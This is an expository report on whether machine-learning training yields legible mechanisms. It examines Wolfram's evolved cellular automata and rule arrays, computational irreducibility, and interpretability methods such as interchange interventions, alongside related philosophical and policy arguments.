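# Does training produce systems we can understand? What small models show about learned mechanisms

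## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their steps. An engineer chooses the general form of a system, then runs an automatic procedure that adjusts its many settings until the outputs come close to what the engineer wanted. The finished system may do its job very well even though nobody, including its makers, can explain how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the inside of a trained system to look for the steps that turn its inputs into its outputs.

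A system that has to return the larger of two numbers, a and b, can use a short procedure: subtract b from a, add the difference to b if it is positive, and otherwise return b. It can also use a tangled calculation, in which several hundred adjustable numbers feed dozens of partial sums that vary with a and b, mostly cancel one another, and leave a total correct to three decimal places. Someone who saw only rounded outputs could not tell the two apart. Returning the larger number is the *target*, the behaviour the system has to produce, and the steps inside the system are its *mechanism*. The question is whether training a system to meet a target tends to produce the readable procedure or the tangled one, and what determines which.

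### How training works

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every value that comes in by a number, the weight of that connection. It adds up the results, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Without the bend that ReLU puts in, any stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum, and no weighted sum picks out the larger of two numbers. With it, one neuron does most of the work:

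larger of a and b = b + ReLU(a − b)

For a = 5 and b = 2, the neuron outputs 3 and the total is 5. For a = 1 and b = 4, the neuron outputs 0 and the total is 4.

Training usually starts from random weights, so the first outputs are useless. The loss is a number that measures how useless, for instance the average squared difference between the outputs and the correct answers over a set of examples. Gradient descent works out, for each weight w, how the loss L would change if w moved very slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L:

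new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step, which the procedure repeats thousands or millions of times. Mutation with rejection changes one setting at random, runs the system again, and undoes the change if the result got worse. It needs no calculus, so it can be used on systems built from on-off parts, which can't be changed very slightly. Both procedures are forms of *selection*, and the weights or rules that selection ends with are the *learned solution*.

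The basic loss depends only on outputs, so two mechanisms with the same outputs get the same loss, however different they are inside. Weight decay changes this slightly by adding a penalty to the loss, typically λ times the sum of all the squared weights, so that weights that don't improve the outputs drift towards zero. Two neurons that exactly cancel each other have no effect on the plain loss, but they increase the loss under weight decay. Small weights don't guarantee a readable mechanism, though. Ten weaker copies of one neuron, suitably scaled, give the same output as the original with the same penalty.

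Most engineers care less about the training examples than about generalisation, which means giving correct outputs for new inputs. A system can fit every example by storing the answers in a table and fail on everything else. It can also learn something that works only for inputs near the examples. If training uses only pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, the loss does not measure what the network does with 50 and 70.

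### Simple target, simple function, simple mechanism

People who call a learned task "simple" may mean the target, the complete function from inputs to outputs (including inputs that nobody scored), or the mechanism that computes the function. Simplicity in one of these does not guarantee simplicity in the next.

Board games illustrate the first gap. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare tic-tac-toe with Go. In both games, the target can be stated in one sentence, "play so as not to lose." Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but they say three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge how good a position is. People have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, largely without success.

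As for the second gap, even a task as simple as finding the larger of two numbers can be done by more than one mechanism. Adding half the sum to half the absolute difference gives the right answer for every pair, and none of the intermediate values need match those of the first procedure. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this ambiguity in a network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found many different circuits, meaning parts of the network that are enough to produce the behaviour by themselves, that reproduced XOR perfectly. A single circuit often had several valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

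Selection also does not reliably find a simple mechanism when one exists. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, used random mutation to find a grid of rules whose pattern dies out after exactly 50 steps. This method normally missed the simple solution that a person can build by hand.

### What it takes to call a mechanism legible

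In this report, a mechanism is *legible* if it has a description that is much shorter than the full record of the system's internal values but still accurate enough to predict what the system does. Researchers can check this in several ways, and a system can pass one check and fail another.

The simplest way to explain a model is to look for a shorter description of its behaviour. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) formalises this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function. Rao proves that any explanation with lower complexity than the model must disagree with the model on some input. If it agreed on every input, the explanation would itself be a program for the model's function that was shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

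The bound is less damaging to interpretability than it sounds, because it depends on the function and not on the number of parameters. A network with a million weights that returns the larger of two numbers still has an exact one-line explanation. There is also no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorem does not help us decide whether a particular network has an explanation that short.

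A short description of the outputs may also miss the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. They also doubt that compression is enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but hardly easier to follow.

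Researchers study the steps by intervening on them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a standard method called the interchange intervention. Researchers take an internal value that the network computed for one input, insert it while the network is processing another, and check whether the proposed algorithm predicts the output. For example, in the network b + ReLU(a − b), the neuron outputs 3 on the input (5, 2). If that 3 replaces the neuron's output on the input (1, 4), the total becomes 4 + 3 = 7. An explanation that interprets the neuron as "the amount by which a exceeds b" correctly predicts 7. Another explanation might interpret the neuron as a switch that selects which number to copy. With the switch set to "copy a", it incorrectly predicts 1, even though both explanations give correct outputs on every ordinary input.

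The usual score for this test is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) places within a general theory of when one causal model is a simplification of another. A perfect score shows that an algorithm fits the network, but an incompatible algorithm may fit just as well. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both matched perfectly, each at several locations among the neurons.

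A more demanding test is to deduce the system's performance from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For b + ReLU(a − b), two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs. If a exceeds b, the neuron outputs a − b and the total is a. Otherwise, the neuron outputs 0 and the total is b.

The same approach works on an imperfect network. Say that training stopped a little early and left the neuron's contribution at 0.9 of what it should be. The output is then too low by 0.1 × (a − b) whenever a is larger, and for a and b drawn evenly and independently from between 0 and 1, the average squared error comes to 0.01 × 1/12, or about 0.0008. This is a *mechanistic estimate*. Sampling a few thousand inputs would give nearly the same figure, but it would do so equally well for a tangle, whereas the deduction is only this cheap for someone who knows what the neuron is for. (Surprise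 accounting, which researchers have tried on networks that find the second-largest number in a list, charges an explanation both for its own length and for whatever it leaves unexplained.)

### Computational irreducibility

The case against expecting mechanisms we can understand rests largely on an idea from the study of cellular automata. In its simplest version, a cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells that all update together in steps. One fixed rule sets each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some produce stripes, and a person can say what the row will look like after a million steps without working through the earlier ones. For other rules, nobody has found such a shortcut.

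In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes, even when its rule is known exactly. He expects this to be very common because of what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. To predict a system in far fewer steps, a predictor has to perform more sophisticated computations than the system does. Wolfram holds that almost everything whose behaviour is not obviously simple, including predictors, computes at the same level of sophistication, so in most cases no predictor can do this. The principle is a broad hypothesis, not a theorem. Proofs for individual systems are scarce. When the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2003),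 rule 110 was the only one they knew to be provably irreducible.

Irreducibility has little to do with description length. A rule of this kind fits into eight bits, so even rule 110 is extremely simple by Rao's measure. But we have no way to use that short description to predict the rule's behavior without computing every step.

An irreducible system can still have a useful explanation, which was Israeli and Goldenfeld's main point. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail within each block, and asked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, makes a seemingly random pattern. If we group its cells in threes, count a block as black only when all three cells are black, and look at every third step, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges and disappear.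 We can therefore easily predict what happens to rule 146's larger black regions, even though there may be no shortcut for predicting its fine detail.

How reassuring this is depends on what the coarse description leaves out. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a simple description of rule 110, but it leaves out almost everything. It tracks only whether one combination of five cells is present, and because the rule never generates that combination, it is always absent after the first step. No general theorem settles whether a trained network has a coarse description that covers the behaviour people care about.

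### What different people expect to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the optimistic position the Principle of Explanatory Optimism (AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2025). It is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise, given as much time, external memory and good explanation as they need. The strong form covers everything important to the system's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it.

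The reason to expect that we can understand trained networks is that a network which generalises must have learned some regularity in its data, and a regularity by definition allows a shorter description. But the network could rely on "alien concepts", which are properties that matter to its computation but that no translation could make understandable to humans.

They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without some version of the principle, and that researchers should move to other work if it is convincingly refuted, but they offer no argument that it is true. The principle also applies to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define in the future. Until someone does, a defender could respond to any hopelessly tangled network by saying it falls outside the class.

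Wolfram expects close to the opposite. In his account, training draws from the enormous variety of things that simple programs do and keeps whatever happens to give the right outputs, rather than building a mechanism step by step. He therefore argues that we shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of how a trained system works. In his view, we can trace every step and confirm that the answer comes out, but there is mostly nothing more to explain.

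He allows that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, regularities that do have a short description, but it is an open question whether the pockets in a trained network concern anything people want to know. He also thinks that the power of machine learning depends on this complexity, so a training method restricted to understandable results would probably lose much of what makes machine learning successful. He judged that the systems he trained look complicated and that one should expect irreducibility, but he did not prove that they are irreducible, so his pictures do not fully establish his conclusion.

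People still defend versions of this view. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of readable rules, which is an expert system (a hand-written rule program of the kind built in the 1980s). Since expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no full explanation can exist. The argument fails at the last step because the weakness of the expert systems people managed to write is no evidence about any others.

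Lillicrap and Kording take a position between the two. A programmer can specify an object-recognition network and its training procedure in fewer than 100 lines of code that students understand. The trained network has millions of weights, and no one they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. So the learning process has a compact description, though the learned solution may not. They think understanding should begin with the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, and suggest the same for brains. They allow that someone may one day find a good intermediate language for trained networks.

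Their reason for pessimism about the learned solution differs from Wolfram's, and experiments can investigate the difference. They attribute the complexity to the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no principle generates such facts, so a system that has absorbed thousands of them cannot have a short description. Where the world is simple, they expect people to be good at building models of it. Wolfram reports tangled solutions even for very simple problems, where there is hardly any outside complexity to absorb, and he attributes them to the way selection searches.

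These expectations differ for small systems with simple targets. A network that learns to add doesn't need to memorise facts about the world, so if its mechanism is still unintelligible, the world's complexity can't be the reason. If the mechanism is legible, Wolfram's claim needs at least an exception. Small systems cannot settle the matter for large ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field as still limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks, and warns that findings from toy models may not carry over. But Wolfram drew his conclusion from models smaller than most of these, so toy models are a fair test of it.

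## Cellular rule arrays trained by random mutation

Wolfram's 2024 essay starts with an ordinary neural network of about 100 parameters, trained on a function that jumps between 0 and 1. Wolfram could plot every value inside the network but couldn't explain how it produced its output, so he began simplifying it to see what learning requires. A network in which each neuron took input from only two others, instead of the whole previous layer, still learned the function. Coarsely rounded weights still gave roughly the right curve. He then dropped continuous numbers and trained cellular automata, because a single picture can show everything an automaton does.

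### One rule for every cell

The automata described earlier have two colours, so a cell and its two neighbours can be in eight different states, and a rule lists the new colour for each. With three colours there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, so the list has 27 entries. Drawing each new row of cells below the last gives a picture in which time runs downwards.

Wolfram searched for a three-colour rule whose pattern, grown from one coloured cell, dies out after exactly 40 steps. He started from a rule that turns everything white and used mutation with rejection, changing one of the 27 entries at a time, until he found a rule that worked. When he repeated the search with different random changes, he got different rules that seemed to work in different ways, and he could not see in any of them the kind of procedure an engineer would design.

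He had introduced this method a few months earlier in the Wolfram Institute essay *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, which explains why the search also has to keep changes that make no difference. In one evolved rule, the pattern used only 18 of the 26 entries that were free to vary. The other eight can each take any of three values, so 3^8 = 6,561 different rules produce the same pattern. The search moves among such rules, often for a long time, until one more change suddenly produces a longer-lived pattern.

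Two results in the same essay limit what the 40-step experiment can show. When the target was exactly 50 steps, most searches among three-colour rules got stuck close to 50, even though rules with a lifetime of exactly 50 exist. Searches usually succeeded only with four colours, which raises the number of possible rules from about 10^12 to about 10^38.

The other result came from checking all of the roughly two billion two-colour rules in which a cell looks at two neighbours on each side. About 75 million of them produce patterns that eventually die, and the longest-lived pattern lasts 308 steps. Some of the long-lived patterns look as if they could have been designed, while the 308-step one looks random and then happens to stop. Since there are no other rules of this kind, a search for patterns that last more than 100 steps can only find complicated ones. The Wolfram Institute essay calls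 this "computational necessity". A complicated solution is therefore not evidence that selection skips simple ones, because there may not be any.

### A separate rule for each cell

The rule array removes that difficulty, since for at least one target we know what a simple solution looks like. The array is a grid in which each cell, at each step, can use either of two rules, and a mutation switches the rule for one cell at one step. Data passes through each of these choices only once, as it does through the weights of a feed-forward network, whereas an ordinary automaton applies the same rule repeatedly, like a recurrent network. Wolfram considered arrays like this in the 1980s but didn't seriously explore them. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (2020) also proposed letting rules vary in space and time as a way to learn binary data.

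Wolfram's first array mixed rule 4 with rule 146. Rule 4 makes a cell black only if it was already black and both neighbours were white. Rule 146 makes a cell black if all three cells were black, or if one neighbour was black and the other two cells were white. The target was a pattern that starts from one black cell and lasts exactly 50 steps. Random mutation produced arrays that met this target, again with a different result each time. Wolfram says a few of the results were simple and needed only a few mutations. Most looked like complicated patterns that happened to stop at the right moment.

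One solution is easy to follow. If every cell runs rule 4, a lone black cell stays black forever, forming a vertical line down the page. Rule 146 turns a lone black cell white, so if we put a single rule 146 on the line at step 50 and leave rule 4 everywhere else, the line ends there. The neighbouring cells stay white because they run rule 4, so no black cells remain.

This is one of the two comparisons the essay's argument depends on. A one-cell placement solves the task, but random mutation doesn't normally find it.

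Suppose a coin flip decides the rule in each cell. The cell directly below a lone black cell is black if it runs rule 4, and each of the cells on either side of it is black if it runs rule 146. These three cells have eight equally likely outcomes, only one of which continues the straight line. A straight line that ends at step 50 requires the right rule in three cells at each of 50 steps, or 150 cells in all, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10^45.

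Each of the other patterns is just as unlikely as the straight line, but there are far more of them. Even a pattern with only one black cell per row can move left, right or straight down at each of 49 steps, so there are 3^49, or more than 10^23, wandering lines with the right lifetime. Patterns with several black cells add many more. The loss measures only the lifetime, so the search doesn't favor the straight line over any of these.

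Wolfram then used an even simpler pair of rules, in which a new cell depends on only two cells above it. The And rule makes the new cell black if both are black, and the Xor rule makes it black if exactly one is. The target was now a lifetime of 30. One run tried 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the final array. None of the solutions he shows looked constructed to him.

Lifetime is an unusual target because it is a single number. The next experiment was closer to ordinary machine learning and returned to the function that jumps between 0 and 1. The position of a black cell in the top row represented the input x, and the position of one in the bottom row represented the answer. The search kept a mutation if the total error over a set of examples did not increase. After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to the right function. Other runs nearly always succeeded too, producing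 different arrays that looked no more orderly.

He also tested this array on every possible top row, including those with several black cells, which had never appeared in training. Most often the bottom row was completely white. The next most common results were a single black cell at one of the two positions that stand for 0 and 1, followed by black cells at both. So the array tended strongly towards the trained answers even on inputs that had no assigned meaning. But he found no simple description of which inputs led to which answer, and small changes to the top row could switch the result.

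Several other designs gave similar results. A small network whose connections either passed a value on or flipped it learned the same function with no errors after 1,000 mutation steps, and its connections still looked random. A very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned to continue a sine wave well beyond its training data but failed on a more complicated curve.

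### Arrays built by hand

The other comparison involves Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into one true-or-false output. A function of three inputs has only eight cases, so we can check an array on all of them. And+Xor arrays can compute any such function that gives false when all its inputs are false, and in Wolfram's trials random mutation always seemed to find an array that worked.

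For the functions that define rules 30 and 110, he compared arrays of different origins. To build one by hand, we first write the function using only And and Xor. With inputs x, y and z, they are:

rule 30 = x Xor y Xor z Xor (y And z)

rule 110 = y Xor z Xor (y And z) Xor (x And y And z)

We can then draw a diagram with one node for each operation and lay it out on the grid. The array is readable because each part corresponds to a part of the formula. Wolfram also used a solver to find the smallest arrays that compute the same functions. These are much more compact, and he could see no structure in them from which a person could tell how they work or even what they compute. Evolved arrays tend to be bigger than the smallest ones but smaller than the ones built by hand, and they look as disorderly as the smallest. He says the same happens with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of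 comparisons that put a list in order.

This result is about size, and it is weaker evidence about understanding than it looks. Wolfram says that we can readily see what the hand-built array is doing "with the evaluation graph as a guide", but nobody drew such a graph for the other arrays. There is also very little to explain in a minimal array. The hardest three-input functions seem to need 15 cells, so a person could trace all eight cases on paper. By definition, a minimal array has no smaller equivalent made of the same parts, so we should expect it to look patternless for much the same reason that a compressed file does.

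The evolved arrays are more relevant because they have more cells than they need. These comparisons don't show whether a person could simplify one of them into something readable.

### An exception

Random mutation accepts any change that does no harm. Wolfram also tried a more systematic search, which tests every possible single change, records the effect of each in what he calls a change map, and makes the best one. This is steepest descent. It is expensive: for an array of 50 by 50 cells, one move takes 2,500 trial runs of 2,500 cells each. (He sketches a cheaper method that works backwards from the output, like the one that neural networks use, and gives similar maps.)

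When he started this search from a uniform And+Xor array, with a target lifetime of 30, it found what he calls a "very 'mechanical' (if slow)" path to a solution. Such a path could consist of changes that each add one step to the lifetime. In an array made only of And, a lone black cell dies at once, since neither of the cells below it has two black cells above. If we change one of those two cells to Xor, the black cell survives for one more step, and we can repeat this below it until the lifetime reaches 30.

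The same kind of array, with the same target, gave a readable solution under one search and one that was hard to follow under another. Steepest descent from a random starting array gave only a somewhat more direct route. Both where the search begins and how it chooses its next move therefore affect the solution we find.

The method never found a satisfactory solution for the numerical function. From almost any starting point, it quickly reached an array that no single change could improve. Wolfram suggests that the search may need to make several changes at once, which a map of single changes doesn't include. So the only search that worked on this harder task was the one that produced tangled solutions.

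### From the pictures to the claim

Wolfram concludes from these pictures that training selects existing complexity that happens to fit the target. He compares engineering to building a wall from bricks of a known shape, and machine learning to building one by fitting together stones that are lying around. In his comparison, the only explanation for the stone wall's pattern is that those stones were available.

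He thinks the search succeeds because computational irreducibility makes the effects of mutations random enough that there is nearly always some way to make progress. Irreducibility is also why he expects no general explanation of the result and thinks that understandable systems would be less capable.

The pictures support the first part of this fairly well. For these targets, this kind of search usually produces tangled rule arrays, even in one case where a simple solution exists. The later parts depend on evidence beyond the pictures.

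Wolfram judged by eye that the arrays contain no mechanism, so he could have missed one. The search also keeps mutations that have no effect, and these scramble cells that don't influence the result, which makes an evolved array look harder to understand than it is. A fairer test would reset those cells to a single rule and examine what remained. The change maps already mark many of them, but Wolfram uses the maps to guide learning, not to explain what the arrays learned. He also doesn't propose a shorter description of an array and test whether it predicts the effect of changing a cell.

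Then there is irreducibility itself, which he presumes without proof. For an ordinary automaton, this presumption has something behind it: the rule is so short that the complexity must come from running it. A rule array is different because it has a free choice in every cell. An array of 50 by 50 cells holds 2,500 bits, and random mutations put them there. If the picture looks random, the simplest explanation is that much of the array *is* random. That may still make it hard to describe, but it is a different reason from irreducibility. (Rule 146, half of his first array, is also the rule for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple coarse description, although their result does not cover arrays that mix it with rule 4.)

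The success of the search isn't strong evidence for irreducibility either. The Wolfram Institute essay includes a toy model with no computation, in which a search moves between points with random fitness values, going to any neighbour that is at least as fit. The search soon gets stuck on a two-dimensional grid, but adding dimensions gives each point more neighbours, which makes it easier to find a way to higher fitness. According to the essay, extra dimensions aren't sufficient by themselves, since the fitness values also need some regularity, but they account for part of the success that irreducibility is supposed to explain. The three-colour searches that stalled just short of 50 steps show that a search on a real automaton can get stuck too.

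The claim that we must give something up to get systems we can understand is even weaker. Wolfram concedes that there might be reducible ways to solve the problems people care about, but says his experiments show that evolution ends up using irreducible ones anyway. That doesn't show that irreducible solutions are necessary. The hand-built arrays for rules 30 and 110 are right in all eight cases, just like the evolved ones, though they use more cells. Wolfram's working notes for the project, in a Wolfram Cloud notebook, list the possibility that "There might still be a reducible 'engineered' solution" next to the idea that what the system learned is irreducible.

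A second Wolfram Cloud notebook only hints at a better argument for his view, which is that a rule array pruned too far will "no longer be teachable". On this view, the surplus cells matter during the search because they give it more possible changes to try, even if the finished system could do without them. Pruning would then hinder training rather than reduce final performance, and simplifying the array after training might avoid the problem. Experiments on language models with sparse weights have since measured how much is lost by making a real network legible.

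None of the searches rewarded simplicity, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the loss included even a small penalty for each cell that differs from its neighbours. Neural networks often train under similar pressures, such as weight decay.

Applying these results to large networks relies on an analogy. A rule array resembles a feed-forward network in that data passes through it once and each part has its own setting. But gradient descent adjusts all the weights together by tiny amounts, and a tiny change to a weight usually makes a tiny change to the output. In a rule array, switching one cell from And to Xor can wipe out a whole pattern. If anything, gradient descent is closer to steepest descent, the search that found the mechanical solution, although that search failed on the numerical function and gradient descent doesn't. Wolfram argues from the Principle of Computational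 Equivalence that such details shouldn't matter much, but whether they matter is the question we are trying to answer.

He does allow for exceptions, because he expects every irreducible system to contain pockets of reducibility. He thinks these pockets make physics possible. Nobody can follow how the molecules in a gas move, for example, but the gas obeys simple laws. He also expects some regularities to become clearer as a network grows, such as the smooth curves in plots of training progress. But he worries that these regularities may be like an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity, with little in them about how the system processes information.

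Wolfram was more hopeful on this point in his earlier Wolfram Institute essay. He wrote that evolved rules usually look a bit different from rules picked at random, with more "apparent mechanism" and some overall coordination, though the details remain messy. When the target was the widest possible pattern for its height, the search found essentially the same idea every time. When it was a width-to-height ratio of 3, the search often found the trivial solution. Wolfram examined the effect of the target more closely in 2025.

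### How others have used the claim

Wolfram reissued the essay as a book in 2025. Readers have sometimes applied its conclusion well beyond automata. In a January 2026 review, Mark Bernstein writes that learning may be a matter of sampling many computations and refining the useful ones, "perhaps in all cases, including animals and people".

The claim also reached AI policy quickly. Dean W. Ball's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, published in Hyperdimensional, responds to a US Senate document that called for considering transparency and explainability requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Ball argues that neural networks, like markets, are emergent orders, which arise from human action without anyone designing them and tend to resist rational explanation. He quotes Wolfram in support and concludes that, if Wolfram is correct, there would seem to be a trade-off between a network's interpretability and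 its power. He says laws that require perfect explainability are unlikely to age well.

The advice about laws doesn't depend on Wolfram, because a rule that demands a perfect explanation of a large network would be hard to satisfy even if we could understand most of the network. The trade-off does depend on him, and it relies on the weakest part of the essay. Ball also expects limits to explanation in networks "far simpler than modern frontier AI models", a claim we can test on small models.

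In an interview that TWiT's *Stephen Wolfram on the Future of Machine Learning* summarises, Wolfram repeats the comparison with the stone wall. He says that machine learning is good for getting things roughly right, but is usually the wrong tool when an answer has to be 100% right.

Some recent experiments with automata do not fit this well. In *Emergent Models*, Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) propose using systems such as cellular automata for machine learning. Three of the five authors list the Wolfram Institute as an affiliation. The team evolved a four-colour automaton with a single rule for all cells, and a short starting pattern that serves as its program. The input was the position of a red cell. The automaton ran until at least half of the non-white cells were blue, and the position of the rightmost red cell at that point was the answer.

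They trained it on whole numbers up to 30 and tested it up to 1,000. For five functions of one number, including x + 1, 2x and the remainder when x is divided by 4, every run got every test answer right. The space-time pictures mostly showed regular geometric patterns that kept their form as the inputs grew. In the remainder task, the red cell moves four places to the left every four steps until the automaton halts. An input of 15 becomes 11, then 7, then 3, which is the answer. This is a mechanism in the full sense because a one-sentence description of it predicts the output for numbers that nobody has run.

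Random changes and selection produced this too, so such a search does not have to result in a tangled mechanism. The scoring did include a small penalty for coloured cells in the starting pattern, but it was at most 0.003, while the penalty for a single answer off by one place was about 0.03. The coloured-cell penalty could only decide between equally accurate candidates, and it applied only to the starting pattern, not to the rule or the picture the rule produced.

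Other differences from the rule arrays probably matter more. The rule and the starting pattern together hold only 140 bits, whereas a table of the training answers for 2x would need about 180. An automaton that small can't store the answers one by one, so it has to use something they have in common. It must also apply the same rule in every cell, which Bocchese and colleagues suggest is why a pattern that works for small numbers keeps working for large ones. Training can patch a rule array one input at a time because each cell has its own choice of rule.

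Bocchese and colleagues also judged the regularity of most of their pictures by eye, although perfect answers far outside the training range are a good reason to trust their judgment. Their method failed on multiplying two numbers, even though there is a simple way to do it that children learn at school. After 800 generations, with a longer starting pattern, it got fewer than 20% of even the training examples right. They can't say whether the cause was too little computing time, a poor way of encoding two inputs, or a kind of automaton that can't multiply.

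## Cellular automata evolved for simple and strict targets

In *Foundations of Biological Evolution* (2024), Wolfram evolved automata by selecting for tall patterns and then for wide ones. Both normally reached high scores "in a complicated and hard-to-understand way", though he noted one pattern with a mechanism he could understand. Each target was to maximize a single quantity. In November 2025 he returned to the same kind of automaton with a broader range of targets, many of which specify an exact result, and found considerably more mechanism.

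### Three blocks of colour

In *What's Special about Life?* (2025), Wolfram asks how selection for a purpose affects the inside of a system. His automata have four colours, and every cell follows the same rule. The rule has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 entries, one for each combination of colours of a cell and its two neighbours. Each run starts from one coloured cell. The pattern can widen by one cell on each side at every step, so after 50 steps the row is up to 101 cells wide. In the main example, the target is for this row to consist of three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow.

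The search again uses mutation with rejection, starting from the rule that turns everything white. In the run that Wolfram follows in detail, the search reached a perfect row after about 4,000 mutations. Many of the early rules made disorderly patterns that got some of the cells right. As the number of errors fell, the disorder took up less of the picture, and the final pattern was almost completely simple.

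With one mutation at a time, only a small fraction of runs reach a perfect row within 10,000 steps. The patterns from the other runs mix orderly parts with patches that look random, and the ones with fewer errors tend to be more orderly. Wolfram calls this mixture *mechanoidal behaviour*. Its usual signs are repeated motifs and parts that work more or less independently of each other. Rules picked at random rarely produce it. Their patterns are mostly either very simple or disorderly nearly everywhere, though often with some regular patches.

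In a mechanoidal pattern, a person can describe how some regions work and use that description to predict them, but has to run the rule to find out what happens in the rest.

### Mutational complexity

Wolfram ran the same search on other target rows and found that it reached the simpler ones sooner and with fewer errors. He defined the *mutational complexity* of a target as the typical number of mutations it takes to find a rule that produces it. He estimated this by repeating the search many times and taking the median number of steps needed to get within a fixed number of errors, such as 20.

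Wolfram also compared the rows using ordinary compression methods, and the rows with short descriptions tended to be the ones that the search found quickly. This comparison matters because if complexity just meant difficulty for the search, complex targets would be harder to reach by definition. Mutational complexity also rises steadily with some numerical targets, such as how many steps a pattern should live or how many steps it should take to repeat.

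The measure depends on the kind of automaton, though. Of the two-colour rules described earlier, the 128 that leave a blank row blank can produce only 14 of the 32 possible rows of five cells after two steps. None of them can produce certain very simple repeating rows. Even when a suitable rule exists, the search may not find it. In one small example with these rules, the search reached the target only about 25% of the time and otherwise got stuck. For the four-colour automata, there are about 10^61 possible rows of 101 cells but only 10^38 rules, so the rules can produce fewer than one row in 10^22.

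To make sure a solution existed, Wolfram also picked rules at random and used their output as the target. When the original pattern looked simple, the search readily found a rule with the same output, sometimes one that worked quite differently. Many errors usually remained after 10,000 steps if the pattern looked complicated. The evidence for mechanism therefore comes from simple targets, and we can't infer much from it about tasks such as recognising clowns and balloons, where Lillicrap and Kording expect the complexity to come from the world.

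### Strict and loose targets

Some simple targets still lead to solutions that are hard to understand. Wolfram repeated the earlier task of finding a pattern that lives for exactly 50 steps, this time with four colours. A few of the solutions have a fairly obvious mechanism, but most have no apparent one.

The patterns that live for exactly 50 steps don't fit well with his own summary of the results. He writes that if evolution fully reaches a solution, there will be a mechanism to see, and that gratuitous complexity remains when evolution stops short. These patterns meet their target exactly but are still gratuitously complex. He explains this by saying that the target isn't stringent enough to eliminate the complexity.

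A rough calculation supports him. If the cells in the last row took their colours at random, the chance of getting the three blocks would be about 1 in 10^61. There are only 10^38 rules, so we wouldn't expect any of them to produce the blocks by accident. A rule that does produce them therefore almost certainly contains something that organises the row.

A target lifetime is much easier to reach by chance. In *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, Houghton (2025) sampled ten million random three-colour rules and found that about 0.14% died after more than 40 steps. His figures imply that roughly one rule in 10,000 dies at any particular step in the forties. There are trillions of three-colour rules, so hundreds of millions have each of these lifetimes, and most need no special organisation to reach it.

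Wolfram also tried an even looser target, where the four colours only have to be equally common in the last row, in any order. About one random row in 250 is as close to equal as 101 cells allow. The search found solutions quickly. In one of them the colours stay balanced at every step, but others happen to balance at step 50 and are unbalanced just before and after it.

The calculation is crude because it treats the cells' colours as independent, which they aren't in real automata. It also leaves out cells that the target doesn't score. In another experiment, the target was a centre column with a stretch of red followed by an equal stretch of blue. Every solution had a clear mechanism around that column and many kinds of complexity further out.

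Wolfram also tightened a target gradually by raising the share of red cells required in the whole pattern. With each increase, the search needed more mutations and the patterns became more regular.

### Selection that tests for robustness

Most solutions to the equal-colours task were fragile, because changing a single cell usually set off a spreading region of changes that ruined the balance. Wolfram therefore tested each new rule both normally and with a few such disturbances, and kept a mutation only if it scored no worse than before in any of these tests. The exact solutions this produced were often simple, but complex behaviour quickly returned when he relaxed the demand for exactness even a little.

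Selecting automata for robustness probably favors simple ones because small changes tend to spread in a disorderly automaton, so a robustness test removes many disorderly rules. Nothing in the procedure rewards short descriptions or readable pictures, so the simplicity is a side effect, as it may be with weight decay in neural networks. Other systems won't necessarily become simpler when they are made robust, since engineers often add backup parts, which make a system harder to understand.

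### How much search is enough

More search helps only if the target is still reachable. Wolfram mapped the possible routes of evolution from a simple starting rule, using two-colour rules in which a cell looks at two neighbours on each side. Of 606,081 routes, only 1,260 lead to the longest-lived pattern. A search that leaves those routes can never reach that pattern, however many mutations it tries.

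More of the three-block runs reached a perfect row when several mutations were allowed at once. Wolfram also mentions a method like gradient descent, which tests every possible mutation and makes the best one. He concludes that such details can have significant effects in particular cases but don't change the overall pattern. This is surprising because, in the rule arrays of 2024, one search found a mechanical solution and another found a tangled one for the same target.

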